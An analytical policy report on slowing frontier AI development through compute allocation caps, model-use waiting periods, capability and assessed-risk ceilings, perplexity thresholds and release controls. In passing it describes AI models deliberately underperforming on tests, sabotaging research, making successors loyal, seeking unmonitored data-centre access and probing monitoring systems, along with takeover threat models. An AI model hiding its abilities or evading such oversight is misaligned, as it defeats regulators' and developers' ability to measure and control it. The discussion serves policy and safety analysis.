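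The AI Futures Project models the effect by assuming that the minimums begin when AI fully automates software engineering. It also assumes that the 25% of compute spent on safety improves capabilities as much as another 5% spent on direct research would, so the effective research share is about 10%.

In November, Larsen and Dean proposed a cap of about 15% on capabilities research instead. They count training, experiments, generating and filtering data, and using models internally to help with any of these, as well as work that improves both safety and capabilities. They illustrate where the chips might go with an example of a company's disclosure before and after it reallocates compute, though the reduction in the example is milder than the 15% cap would require.

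| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, with the results used in training | 2% | 1% |
| Safeguards that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period of extremely fast AI-driven progress, by a year. They think a year is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover and would use the time to set up something more durable, such as an international agreement. They published quickly and say they aren't very confident in any detail.

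### How much time a cut buys

A large cut in the share of compute a company uses for capabilities research might delay that research by only about a year. Suppose the company's total compute grows *g*-fold each year and it cuts the capabilities share from 64% to 19%. Its capabilities compute returns to the old level after ln(64/19)/ln(*g*) years, or about 1.1 years if *g* is 3. From then on, its capabilities compute grows as fast as it did before the cut but stays 1.1 years behind where it would have been without the cut.

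The result depends a good deal on *g*. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts growth in OpenAI's stock of compute at about 2.2-fold a year. Gan uses fourfold, partly because Anthropic's spending on compute doubled about every six months from mid-2025 to mid-2026.

| Capabilities share after the cut, from 64% | Setback if *g* = 2.2 | Setback if *g* = 3 | Setback if *g* = 4 |
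|---|---|---|---|
| 19% | 1.5 years | 1.1 years | 0.9 years |
| 15% | 1.8 years | 1.3 years | 1.0 years |
| 10% | 2.4 years | 1.7 years | 1.3 years |

Larsen and Dean's estimate of a year is plausible by this measure. Epoch AI expects construction times to lengthen by around a year for every tenfold increase in scale. If so, *g* will fall even without a law, and a cut of the same size will last longer.

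The cut is a one-time setback. If capabilities grow at a steady rate, a company that is 1.1 years behind still progresses at that rate. AI labour changes this because stronger models speed up research, so progress accelerates. A company that is behind has weaker models to help with its research, so at any given date it progresses more slowly, and the gap in capability widens even if the gap in time stays at 1.1 years.

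If AI labour makes progress fast enough, much of the acceleration could happen before total compute has grown much. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* models that case with a modified version of the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. It compares a company with fixed compute and staff to one that loses 90% of its research compute and then stays fixed. The company with less compute takes about six times as long to move between capability levels, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8.

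Progress falls by less than a factor of ten because software partly compensates. The company keeps the models it has already trained, and better algorithms make each remaining chip more productive. But it now needs better algorithms to reach any given capability, and each further improvement is harder to find. If the cut reduces research effort by a factor *R*, and *β* measures how quickly improvements get harder, the slowdown works out at

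10^(*β*/(1 + *β*)) × *R*^(1/(1 + *β*)).

The slowdown approaches a factor of 10 when improvements get harder very quickly, and a factor of *R* when they hardly get harder at all. For example, if research effort rises with the square root of compute, *R* is about 3.2, and with *β* at 1 the company progresses 5.6 times more slowly.

Most of the uncertainty in the sixfold estimate comes from not knowing how fast software is improving today. It also depends on how strongly research responds to compute, a figure the modellers took from a poll of AI researchers. The estimate may be too low, because the post treats training as one continuous run, and a company that had to start a new model from scratch would suffer more from the cut.

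With a sixfold slowdown, progress that would have taken two months takes a year. Progress that would have taken two years would take less than twelve, because total compute would keep growing. If compute triples each year (*g* = 3), a company recovers from a tenfold cut in about 2.1 years. Limiting compute therefore lengthens a sudden burst of progress by a much larger factor than a long period of gradual progress.

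Gan's model combines both effects, since total compute keeps growing and stronger models do faster research. The pace of capabilities research rises with the square root of the compute it gets. The period of rapid progress lasts 18 months if half of all compute goes to capabilities research. With a research share *x*, it lasts

12 × log₂(1 + 1.83/√(*x*/0.5)) months.

A 15% cap extends the 18 months to about 25, and a 10% share extends them to about 28. If compute didn't grow, halving the share would add 7.5 months instead of about four.

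### Who gives up the compute

Most allocation proposals take compute from capabilities research, but a regulator could instead take compute used to serve customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* compares the two options by how much each reduces the chance of catastrophe per unit of service that customers lose.

Gan starts with 50% of compute in capabilities research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. Some danger builds up each month a company operates models of a given capability, and some comes with each gain in capability, no matter how slowly it arrives. Half of the usual progress in safety needs no dedicated compute, and the rest has diminishing returns from added compute, so doubling the compute for safety speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

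If compute is taken from customers, they get less service until the end of the period, but new capabilities aren't delayed. If it is taken from capabilities research instead, customers keep their service but wait longer for better models. In Gan's main case, the extra time for safety research outweighs the longer exposure to each generation of models, and a unit of compute taken from capabilities research reduces the danger by 25% more than a unit taken from customers. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes, taking compute from customers would reduce the danger more.

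Whether the larger reduction is worth the wait depends on how much compute customers can take over when capabilities research ends. If they can immediately use all the compute it no longer needs, delay hurts them a great deal, and they lose less by giving up compute during the period. If they can't use any of it, they lose less when the compute comes from capabilities research. The better option changes when customers can use 63.5% of all compute after the research ends.

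A rule that moves half of a company's chips to customers works smoothly only if customers want that much computing and the hardware can provide it. Chips and data centres built for training may not suit customers' needs. Anthropic has warned in a financial filing that some of its infrastructure could prove poorly suited if its needs change, though it also said that demand for compute has historically exceeded its supply.

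Gan's answer also changes if a company starts with more than 64% of its compute in capabilities research, because a small cut to that research then causes less delay. Gan cites accounts in which one frontier company spent at least 73% of its compute budget on things other than paying customers, and concludes that the compute should come from research even if customers could use all of it later. But that spending includes safety research and perhaps free users, so the share for capabilities research could be below 64%. Taking compute from research also sacrifices less when customers have already given up a lot, because their remaining compute is worth more to them.

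If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the best customer-funded plan Gan tested lowers it to 14%. That plan devotes a large share of compute to safety early, when the most danger remains to be reduced and each share is less useful to customers because the total is smaller. The AI Futures Project would instead raise its safety minimum gradually, with good reason, because regulators need practice at telling what companies do with their compute. Gan assumes regulators can already see and enforce every allocation, so his results omit the benefit of that practice, but they do suggest that a slow start adds substantial risk.

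### Relabelled research and customer data

An allocation rule gives a company a reason to report its capabilities research as safety work or as inference for customers. Even honest staff might favor these labels if their project would otherwise have to stop.

Larsen and Dean's broad definition of capabilities work helps prevent mislabelling, because work that benefits both safety and capabilities counts towards the cap. Companies would also publish descriptions of perhaps 30 of the projects they had labelled as non-capabilities work, chosen at random in proportion to compute, so a company that mislabelled a few large projects would probably have to describe one of them. If the mislabelled projects used 10% of the compute in that category, 30 draws would include at least one of them about 96% of the time. Someone outside the company would still have to recognise from the description that the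 project was mislabelled.

Larsen and Dean argue that, with stronger checks on companies' compute disclosures, auditors could keep the error to about 6% even if a company tried hard to deceive them. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that reported 15% might really be using 21%. At *g* = 3, its setback from a starting share of 64% would then be about 1.0 years instead of 1.3, which would make the rule noticeably weaker but not pointless.

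Serving customers can also improve a company's next model. The company might train on its customers' conversations, or pay another firm to generate and grade training data with the company's model and send back the results. It could then report most of this work as external inference. The AI Futures Project would forbid frontier companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customer data. Larsen and Dean would count customer inference as capabilities compute if the company later trained on the resulting data.

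Counting the compute that produced customer data against a company's research allowance is milder than banning use of the data, because the company could still learn from real use. But a small amount of customer data may be far more valuable than the compute that produced it, since people outside the company have supplied the problems and often shown whether the answers worked. A ban avoids the need to value the data, but companies would lose information about how their models fail in practice. That information can help with safety, so a ban would probably need an exception for investigating failures, and companies could then dispute what the exception covers.

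Companies could also do research on chips they don't own. felipecalerof would count any computing that a company controls or pays for if the results help its research, and would combine the use of related firms so that a company couldn't split itself in two to get a second allowance. An auditor can also subtract customer inference from the company's total compute and check whether the remainder matches the research it reports. This check fails if the company has disguised research as customer inference, so felipecalerof keeps a cap on training runs as a backstop, because one enormous run is much harder to disguise as inference for thousands of customers.

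### Slowing at the wrong stage

The AI Futures Project objects that a constant share slows companies mainly while their models are weak, and this also holds in Gan's model. A company whose share falls from 50% to 15% starts at 55% of the pace it would otherwise have had at the same capability. By the end of the period it reaches 84% of that pace, because it gets to each capability later, when it has more chips.

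To hold the company at 55% throughout, a regulator would have to lower the cap gradually from 15% to about 2.7%, and the period would last 33 months instead of 25. Capping compute at a fixed amount would have a similar effect to lowering the percentage, since total compute keeps growing. felipecalerof proposes capping each company's annual research compute at a fixed amount, which the government could raise at whatever rate it chose, and taxing research compute progressively just below the cap. A company with an approved safety case could earn a higher cap.

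A fixed limit on computing power brings more developers close to the frontier, because large companies reach the limit first while smaller ones catch up. A percentage limit restricts every company in proportion to its size, so the leader stays ahead. Governments that worry most about the number of developers racing each other may therefore prefer a percentage limit and lower it over time.

The choice of stage also affects when a limit should begin. felipecalerof argues that people can prepare best just before a dangerous capability arrives, when models are similar enough to the dangerous ones to be useful for study but not yet strong enough to cause the worst harm. IFP likewise suggests setting thresholds for risky kinds of automated AI research and moving resources to other uses only after a company crosses one. A limit imposed much earlier would sacrifice useful progress and might have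 lost public support by the time it mattered.

Nobody knows exactly where the dangerous stage begins, and a government that waits for it may act only after companies have passed it. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing makes sense once AI has roughly automated software engineering, which its members' median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. They disagree about whether to pace aggressively today, but they all support a moderate trial now so that regulators and companies gain experience. That experience seems a better reason to start early than the extra months, because so much depends on auditors learning to classify compute.

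### Idle chips and the end of a limit

A limit on research doesn't stop companies from accumulating chips. When the limit ends, companies can move all of those chips into research at once, and capabilities may advance faster than if there had never been a limit. People call this accumulated potential an overhang, or "dry tinder". The chips don't have to sit idle during the limit, because companies can also reassign chips that were serving customers.

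Suppose, in Gan's model, the government imposes a 15% cap for 18 months and then lifts it completely. By then, the company has the capability it would otherwise have reached in month 12, so it is six months behind. But it has twice as many chips as it would have had at that stage, and it covers the last and most dangerous part of the period in 4.4 months instead of six. Overall, it finishes 4.4 months late.

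For the same reason, felipecalerof thinks that a six-month pause long before the dangerous stage would achieve nothing or do slight harm. Hardware and algorithms would keep improving, so the next training runs would be larger and more efficient. The longer the pause lasted, the more a company would gain by breaking it, because the overhang would let it jump further ahead.

The best remedy is to keep the limit in place through the dangerous stage and relax it gradually. In the example, the government could raise the cap in steps after month 18 and stop if something went wrong. Some of the overhang might also disappear by itself. If companies expect a limit to last for years, they may order fewer chips, and manufacturers who sell less will improve their products more slowly. Customers may want so much computing that companies are reluctant to take it away. But moving chips to customers raises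 revenue, which companies could spend on more chips.

The overhang is a bigger problem for an international agreement, because the agreement could last for many years and then collapse. As a deterrent, the AI Futures Project has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction", in which countries could destroy each other's AI chips if one broke the agreement. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* doubts that countries could act quickly enough. If the other countries took several days to detect a violation, the burst of AI progress might already be over. Or the violator might copy its new models and algorithms elsewhere before losing its data centres, and start the race to rebuild with a decisive lead.

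Forethought also worries that the violator could use millions of AIs, each as capable as a human expert, to look for weaknesses in the monitoring system. It suggests that AI models everywhere should have safeguards against helping with this. The AI Futures Project considers the problem less serious for a limit in one country, which probably wouldn't last as long. But a domestic limit could still end suddenly after an election or a foreign breakthrough, so legislators would do well to specify in advance how quickly companies may move their chips back into research.

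## Limits on the development process

A government can slow a company without restricting its chips. It can delay the use of each new model in research, forbid models above a certain capability until safeguards improve, or limit the risk a company may create. These controls apply inside the company, often long before a model's release, so regulators need to know what unreleased models can do and how the company's researchers use them.

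### Waiting periods

A new model speeds up work on its successor, which is then better at helping to build the next one. A waiting period adds a fixed delay to this feedback loop. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reactor's chain reaction from running away. He also wants people to have time to study a new model before it helps build another.

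The proposed waiting periods differ widely. Anthropic's own wait is 14 days, though the company may lengthen it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*. Amodei recommends a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, and Freedom Bunker reports that a qualified agency could extend it. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier.

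Suppose a company takes four months to build each model and so produces three generations a year. If all work on the next model had to stop during a three-month wait, each generation would take seven months, and the company would produce about 1.7 a year. With a 14-day wait, it would produce about 2.7.

These figures overstate the slowdown, because researchers can keep using older models. Suppose each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as its predecessor, and improvements get harder at a rate that would keep each generation at four months without a rule. In three months with the older model, the company does work that would take two months with the new one. It then needs two more months with the new model, so a generation takes five months instead of seven.

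| Wait | Generations a year if all work stops | Generations a year if older models help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 14 days | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 60 days | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 90 days | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Nine months | 0.9 | 1.8 |

If a wait of *w* days is shorter than a generation, it adds *w*(1 − 1/*k*) days to each generation, where *k* is the speed-up from one model to the next. A 90-day wait adds 15 days if *k* is 1.2, and 60 days if *k* is 3.

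The speed-up from one model to the next is probably below 1.5 today. According to Tech Trenches, METR estimates that Anthropic has doubled its pace, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI use probably accounts for around 80% of the gain. If so, the pace would have risen to 1.2 times its earlier level without AI, which means AI sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (2 ÷ 1.2) over several models. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate closely.

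The actual delay could be even smaller, because companies start designing a successor before the current model is finished, and a large training run occupies the chips for months no matter which model wrote the code.

A waiting period slows development more as AI takes over more of the research. However fast the research becomes, a 90-day wait permits only about four rounds a year in which each model helps build the next. A 60-day wait permits six and a 14-day wait permits 26, so Anthropic's current rule would hardly restrain runaway self-improvement. The AI Futures Project considers this growing effect an advantage of long waits, because people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself should expect the rule to slow development only slightly.

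Andrew Yoon, head of research at the nonprofit CivAI, calls Amodei's proposed waits "too fast" and says AI progress could still accelerate dramatically under them, according to Common Dreams (2026). The arithmetic supports him, since even a 90-day wait allows four rounds a year, more than the three in the example without any rule.

A waiting period also doesn't limit how much a model improves in each round. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki warns that AI could produce an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. He thinks the usual focus on full automation misses this danger, because AI could cause a sudden jump by contributing to only one part of the process. If an older, permitted model found a much better training method, the next model could be far stronger even if the company had observed the waiting period.

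Companies might also divide a large advance into many small updates. According to Diario TI, Amodei's legal wait would apply to much more capable models, so someone would have to decide how large an advance triggers it. The nine-month rule avoids this problem because it depends on when a model finished training. It also covers any AI used in research, including models a company rents from a rival.

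Requiring a company to wait before using a new model for AI research can make the research safer, even if it barely slows the work. The AI Futures Project points out that a long wait postpones the point at which a model could sabotage AI research or make its successor loyal to itself. The company would also probably release the model to the public before using it for research, which reverses today's usual order. Outsiders could then discover the model's flaws before the company used it to develop the next one.

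Most of these benefits depend on letting safety researchers use the new model during the wait, as Anthropic's rule does. The AI Futures Project would prefer to exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or easy to exploit. It also offers a compromise that combines the wait with its minimum for published safety research and bans using recent AI models for any other safety work.

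An auditor enforcing the wait would have to decide whether a model's past work counted as AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to do this. Amodei suggests an evaluator could decide which work is exempt, but Tech Trenches objects that he doesn't provide for anyone to check Anthropic's 14 days or to publish a record of the jobs that used the new model.

### A ceiling on capability

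Amodei's fifth principle, pacing, would require companies to meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable, according to Common Dreams. A waiting period, by contrast, ends after a set number of days whether or not the model is safe. Tech Trenches describes a government agency that sets capability thresholds and can block a model that crosses one without matching safeguards. For example, the agency might forbid models that can do a month of research unsupervised until developers show that their monitoring would catch such a model misbehaving.

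Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) reports that the government could block training and internal use as well as commercial release, subject to a defined administrative process. The ceiling can affect the pace of development only if the government has power over training and internal use.

Amodei prefers capability thresholds because, he argues, compute caps go out of date. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, gives this argument some support. More efficient use of compute appears to be a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research, and a limit on the amount of compute doesn't account for it.

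However, a ceiling has the same side effects as a fixed limit on compute. Rivals catch up with the leader, and an overhang of chips, data and better algorithms builds up until the ceiling rises. A regulator could reduce this problem by raising the ceiling in small steps and testing the models after each one.

Altman and Brockman propose two principles in the OpenAI post. The first would limit how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, because even a perfectly aligned system may be impossible to control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. These limits could rise as confidence in safety techniques increases and as human capabilities grow. The second, which resembles Amodei's plan, would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

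The two principles could require different limits. A reliable way to align any model would remove much of the reason for Amodei's ceiling, but Altman and Brockman would still want a limit relative to people. In a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes in full, Altman expects monitorability and alignment to limit progress at first. Soon after, he writes, society will have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming. He calls this a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot.

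Diario TI notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would verify it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. They do say that, at the first threshold, a company should be allowed to proceed only if people can monitor its models. They would rely on standards that companies agree among themselves, whereas Amodei wants a law.

### Perplexity as the yardstick

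OpenAI proposes to measure these thresholds partly by perplexity. A model reads a text in fragments called tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. If the token that actually comes next had probability *p*₁ in the first position, *p*₂ in the second, and so on over *N* tokens, the model's log-perplexity is

−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*N*,

where *n* = *N*. Perplexity is *e* raised to that power. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

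Pachocki published log-perplexities for OpenAI's models, measured on the company's internal code. The perplexities in the table assume natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model used on open mathematical problems | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
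| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown, but probably transformative |

All the progress from the first ChatGPT to AI that produces new mathematics falls within 0.23 points, so a ceiling would require precise measurements. If two companies' tests differed by 0.02 points for the same model, that would be a quarter of the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Pachocki gives an example of a safety milestone that developers should reach before crossing a common limit, which is a successor to today's monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Perplexity can still measure progress when older benchmarks have become too easy. Developers also routinely extrapolate from small training runs to large ones, so a regulator might be able to ask for a predicted perplexity before a large run begins.

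However, perplexity can miss very large gains, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, came from later training and reasoning. If governments had set a perplexity limit just below GPT-4's score in 2023, companies could have made most of that progress without crossing it.

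Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about, as Pachocki acknowledges, so a regulator can't infer from a score whether a model can design a virus. This is the strongest reason not to use perplexity alone, and Altman and Brockman want other evaluations alongside it. No one knew in advance which abilities would appear at which score, so a limit at 0.70 might stop development just before a dangerous ability appears, or just after. Perplexity also can't show how far a model exceeds people, because predicting the next token of OpenAI's code is a poor measure of human intelligence.

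The lowest possible score, or floor, is unknown too. Some text is unpredictable even for an ideal model, and as models approach the floor, smaller reductions in perplexity reflect larger gains in intelligence. Moving from a log-perplexity of 0.76 to 0.68 removes half the remaining error if the floor is 0.60, but only about a sixth if it is 0.30. A regulator that doesn't know the floor can't tell how large a gain in intelligence it is allowing.

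Comparing companies' models is possible but difficult, because models divide text into tokens differently, and one that uses longer tokens makes fewer but harder predictions. Microsoft avoided this problem when it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's evaluation set, because the model already used OpenAI's tokens. thezvi reports that it scored 0.819, close to the score of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests that other companies may need to report the error per byte of text. They would also need a shared test that nobody can train on.

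### Models that look weaker than they are

A company near a capability ceiling has a reason to make its models look weaker than they are. It could train them to do badly on tests, or give auditors a weaker version than its researchers use. A model might also underperform on its own if it recognised a test and had a reason to hide an ability. Pachocki expects models to get better at recognising both tests and training.

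The AI Futures Project suggests exposing deliberate underperformance by giving a model some extra training on AI research tasks. A model that already has the ability should improve quickly, while one that lacks it should improve more slowly. Automated auditors could also search the company's research records for signs that staff had trained the model to do badly. Both methods require access to the model's weights or to internal records, so a ceiling based only on public test scores would be easy to evade.

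A test run in good faith can also underestimate a model if nobody has yet found the right way to use it. Step-by-step reasoning revealed abilities that had not appeared in earlier uses of similar models. Regulators therefore need to set limits somewhat below the level of capability they consider dangerous, even when they trust the company, and must accept that this margin will sometimes block a harmless model.

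Regulators could avoid a single scale by setting a separate threshold for each dangerous ability. Anthropic has said it prefers capability evaluations, but thezvi objects that the company hasn't named a concrete alternative to perplexity. According to Diario TI, Amodei has welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure.

### A ceiling on assessed risk

A regulator could limit risk directly. Under the AI Futures Project's proposal, several independent assessors with employee-level access to a company would estimate the chance that its work causes an existential catastrophe during a coming period. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates, using the same weights for every company, and forbid any company from letting its average risk exceed a set level, such as 1% a month.

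The estimates have to look ahead because a disaster could be irreversible. Assessors would examine a company's plans as well as its models. They might ask what it would do if a training run produced a much more capable model than expected, or if a model tried to gain unmonitored access to the data centre. They would also ask whether managers would follow those plans, and whether a named person had the power to withdraw a dangerous model.

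The 1% figure comes from an example in which a well-run system of assessment reduces the chance of an AI takeover from 75% to around 40%. If three companies each have a 1% risk per month, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.99³, or about 97%, after one month and 0.99³ᵗ after *t* months. It falls to 60% after about 17 months, so the 40% figure is correct for a period of about that length.

A monthly ceiling on risk doesn't limit the total risk, because slower development exposes people to more months of it. Spreading a 75% chance of catastrophe over 18 months and three companies gives about 2.5% a month for each, so a 1% ceiling cuts the monthly risk by about 60%. But if the ceiling made the period last 30 months and all three companies stayed at the limit, the total chance of catastrophe would be about 60%. To keep it at 40% over 30 months, the government would have to set the ceiling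 near 0.57%. A fourth company would add its own 1% a month unless the government lowered everyone's limit.

Even a 1% monthly risk is extremely high by the standards of other industries. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure condition per flight hour. A risk of 1% a month is about 1.4 in 100,000 per hour, roughly 14,000 times as high, and the disaster would be far worse than a plane crash. The AI Futures Project acknowledges the gap but thinks even 1% may be very hard to achieve during rapid change. It also wants limits for lesser disasters, from catastrophic harm up to extinction.

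The aviation figure is based on better evidence. Engineers can test aircraft parts until they fail and combine the results, whereas nobody has seen an AI takeover. METR's existing reports on frontier developers give no numerical risk estimates.

It would also take a long time to learn from experience whether the assessors were right. Suppose three companies each create the same monthly risk of catastrophe, and an observer initially thinks 1% and 0.1% are equally likely. After a year without a catastrophe, the observer should be only about 58% confident in the lower figure. Assessors could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten for years without anyone noticing.

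The assessors would also need to agree on what counts as an irreversible takeover. A late threshold, such as more than a billion deaths, is clear, but governments might have lost the power to intervene long before it is reached. An earlier threshold, such as a chief executive losing the ability to turn off the company's own data centre, is more useful but more open to dispute.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, argue that case-by-case regulation will fail because nobody knows how to determine a model's future dangers reliably. They fear companies would continue dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval", as Common Dreams reports. Their objection also applies to a capability ceiling if the ceiling rises whenever an official accepts a safety case. The objection matters less when assessors can recognise poor safety work, even if they can't quantify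 the danger, because a government could still use their findings to stop a project.

The AI Futures Project acknowledges two other gaps in risk ceilings. A company could meet a monthly limit without doing the long-term alignment research that later models will need. An assessor looking at one company's immediate risk may also give too little weight to the danger that another country will steal the company's model and use it carelessly.

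### Limiting risk and delay together

Li Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* examines whether a government can limit delay as well as risk. In his main scenario, no stage of development may arrive more than 12 months late, because a foreign rival might otherwise take the lead. The government must set both limits before it knows how productive safety research is.

In Gan's model, lessons from safety research on weaker models also make later models less dangerous. Without any such research, the last model of the period would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers must halve its danger about 5.8 times.

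At the productivity Gan assumes, each halving takes at least 2.9 months, and all of them together take at least 17.2 months, even if the company devotes all its compute to safety. Development would take 18 months at full speed, and the company may delay it by 12 months, so it has 30 months in total. The company can therefore keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes (17.2 ÷ 30).

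That is a minimum for any rule, because the company also needs compute to develop its models. Gan shows that a strategy he calls learn-then-replay comes close to this minimum. The company first devotes all its compute to safety research, then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed. In his scenario total compute quadruples each year, so after a 12-month delay the company can repeat the path with one-eighth of its compute instead of one-half and put the other seven-eighths into further safety research.

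This version of the strategy works if safety research is about 69% as productive as assumed, or 21% above the minimum. The chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose 13% over five years, all of it early, since they receive nothing during the first two years. The loss looks modest because the services become much more valuable later. A company that depends on customers to pay for its chips would have trouble surviving those two years.

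If the government knew that safety research was as productive as Gan assumes, the company could start development after 7.5 months of that research, which would reduce customers' five-year loss to 4.1%.

The strategy depends on early lessons remaining useful for later models. Gan finds that the productivity needed to keep both promises is less certain if early research is less productive or its lessons lose value. Even if time is worth more near the end, as the AI Futures Project expects, a company can't wait until then to start, because a late pause doesn't undo an earlier breach of the ceiling.

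Gan also shows what happens under each rule if safety research is less productive than expected. With fixed shares of compute, new models arrive on schedule but are more dangerous than planned, whereas a risk ceiling delays them but keeps their danger within the permitted level. This comparison assumes assessors can measure the danger correctly. If they can't, a company under a risk ceiling could miss the deadline and still release a model that is more dangerous than intended.

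### When each limit takes effect

| Control | When it restricts a company | What the regulator must observe | How much judgement it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | After each new model finishes training | Which models researchers use, and for what | Least: someone must separate capabilities research from exempt work |
| Capability ceiling | When the next model would exceed the ceiling | The capabilities of unreleased models | More: someone must set the level and decide whether safeguards justify raising it |
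| Risk ceiling | Whenever assessed risk is too high, including during training | Models, security, safeguards and company plans | Most: someone must estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened |

A waiting period starts affecting companies early, before anyone has agreed which capabilities are dangerous. The AI Futures Project's modelling suggests that, compared with minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research, a nine-month waiting period would allow faster progress while models are weak and slower progress once they are strong. More of its delay would therefore come at the stage when the project thinks time is most valuable.

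A capability ceiling places no burden on a company until the company gets near it, but by then there is little time to fix a bad measurement. If regulators can test only finished models, the company may already have the dangerous model by the time they act. A risk ceiling can stop a project at any point, including before a training run starts if assessors consider the run too dangerous.

A waiting period and a capability ceiling could cover some of each other's weaknesses. The waiting period still works when a capability test is wrong, and the ceiling can stop a large jump that the waiting period would allow. A third option is to limit the capability of the models that help with research, but not of the models a company trains or sells. The AI Futures Project thinks a permanent limit of this kind in a single country would be feasible only if the limit were fairly high.

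### Too weak or too strong

Some legislators think slowing AI development is not enough. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules exist, according to Common Dreams. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna also called for a ban on self-improving AI, along with mandatory liability and criminal penalties. A ban on superintelligence amounts to a permanent ceiling on capability. Officials would not need to judge safeguards, but they would still have to decide when a model surpasses people.

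Other critics doubt that Anthropic wants strong limits. Charlie Bullock of LawAI agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but told readers on X to judge the company by its lobbying. A draft federal bill from Anthropic leaked in October. Tech Trenches reports that it would have let only the Commerce Department ask a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Most of the limits in this section could not work under such a test, because they are meant to apply well before a disaster is imminent.

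Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft bill didn't contain everything the company wanted. He said some ideas, including those on pacing, were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether and how to turn them into policy language. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi quotes this explanation but considers it a very bad sign that Anthropic circulated such a weak starting point as late as September. Amodei's November essay was more ambitious, though it named no bill or sponsor for the speed limit.

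The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam objects that Amodei's plan gives officials a kill switch over AI without explaining what would restrain those officials. Freedom Bunker also reports his complaint that established companies would write the rules and shut out newcomers. Hot Air alleges that the outside auditors would come from a network that Anthropic and its associates fund and control. Whether or not that allegation is true, a government would need assessors who don't depend on the companies they assess.

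The complaint about officials applies most to a risk ceiling, which depends on the assessors' judgement, and much less to a 90-day wait for every company. The complaint about newcomers applies mainly to the cost of testing and assessment, which large companies can afford more easily. A capability ceiling helps newcomers in one way, because they can catch up while the leaders wait.

The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) doubts that the danger is real. It notes that Amodei was OpenAI's research director in 2019, when the company withheld the full version of GPT-2 over fears of fake news and spam that now look exaggerated. That is a fair reason to demand evidence for each new warning. But GPT-2 could barely write coherent paragraphs, while the models of 2026 have broken into other organisations' systems, so the earlier mistake is weak evidence that fears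 about them are exaggerated.

A more practical objection is that a wait of 60 to 90 days would use up much of an American company's lead, which Amodei says is rarely more than a few months. But if all American companies face the same wait, the leader's rivals lose about as much time as the leader does. Companies can also keep using their older models during the wait, so each loses less time than the law prescribes. A company would therefore lose ground mainly to developers outside the law's reach.

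## Limits on release and use

A government can also limit which models a company releases, to whom, and for what purposes, without restricting the company's chips or research. Governments already approve, restrict and recall many other products, so these controls are the most familiar. They can reduce some serious harms, but they do much less to slow development, because a company can keep using a model it is not allowed to sell.

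### Six controls on deployment

| Control | What the developer may not do | Does it remove an option or set conditions? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | Release a model until a regulator agrees | It removes the option until then. The tests required for approval are conditions on conduct. |
| Staged release | Offer a model to everyone at once | It removes the option of an immediate wide release. It also sets conditions if each stage depends on results from the last. |
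| Access by tier of user | Offer the strongest models to people nobody has vetted | It removes some customers and sets conditions, such as identity checks, for serving others. |
| Limits by sector | Supply a model for certain kinds of work | It removes the option, but only in those sectors. |
| Tax that rises with capability | Nothing, as long as somebody pays the tax | Neither. It makes use of the strongest models dearer. |
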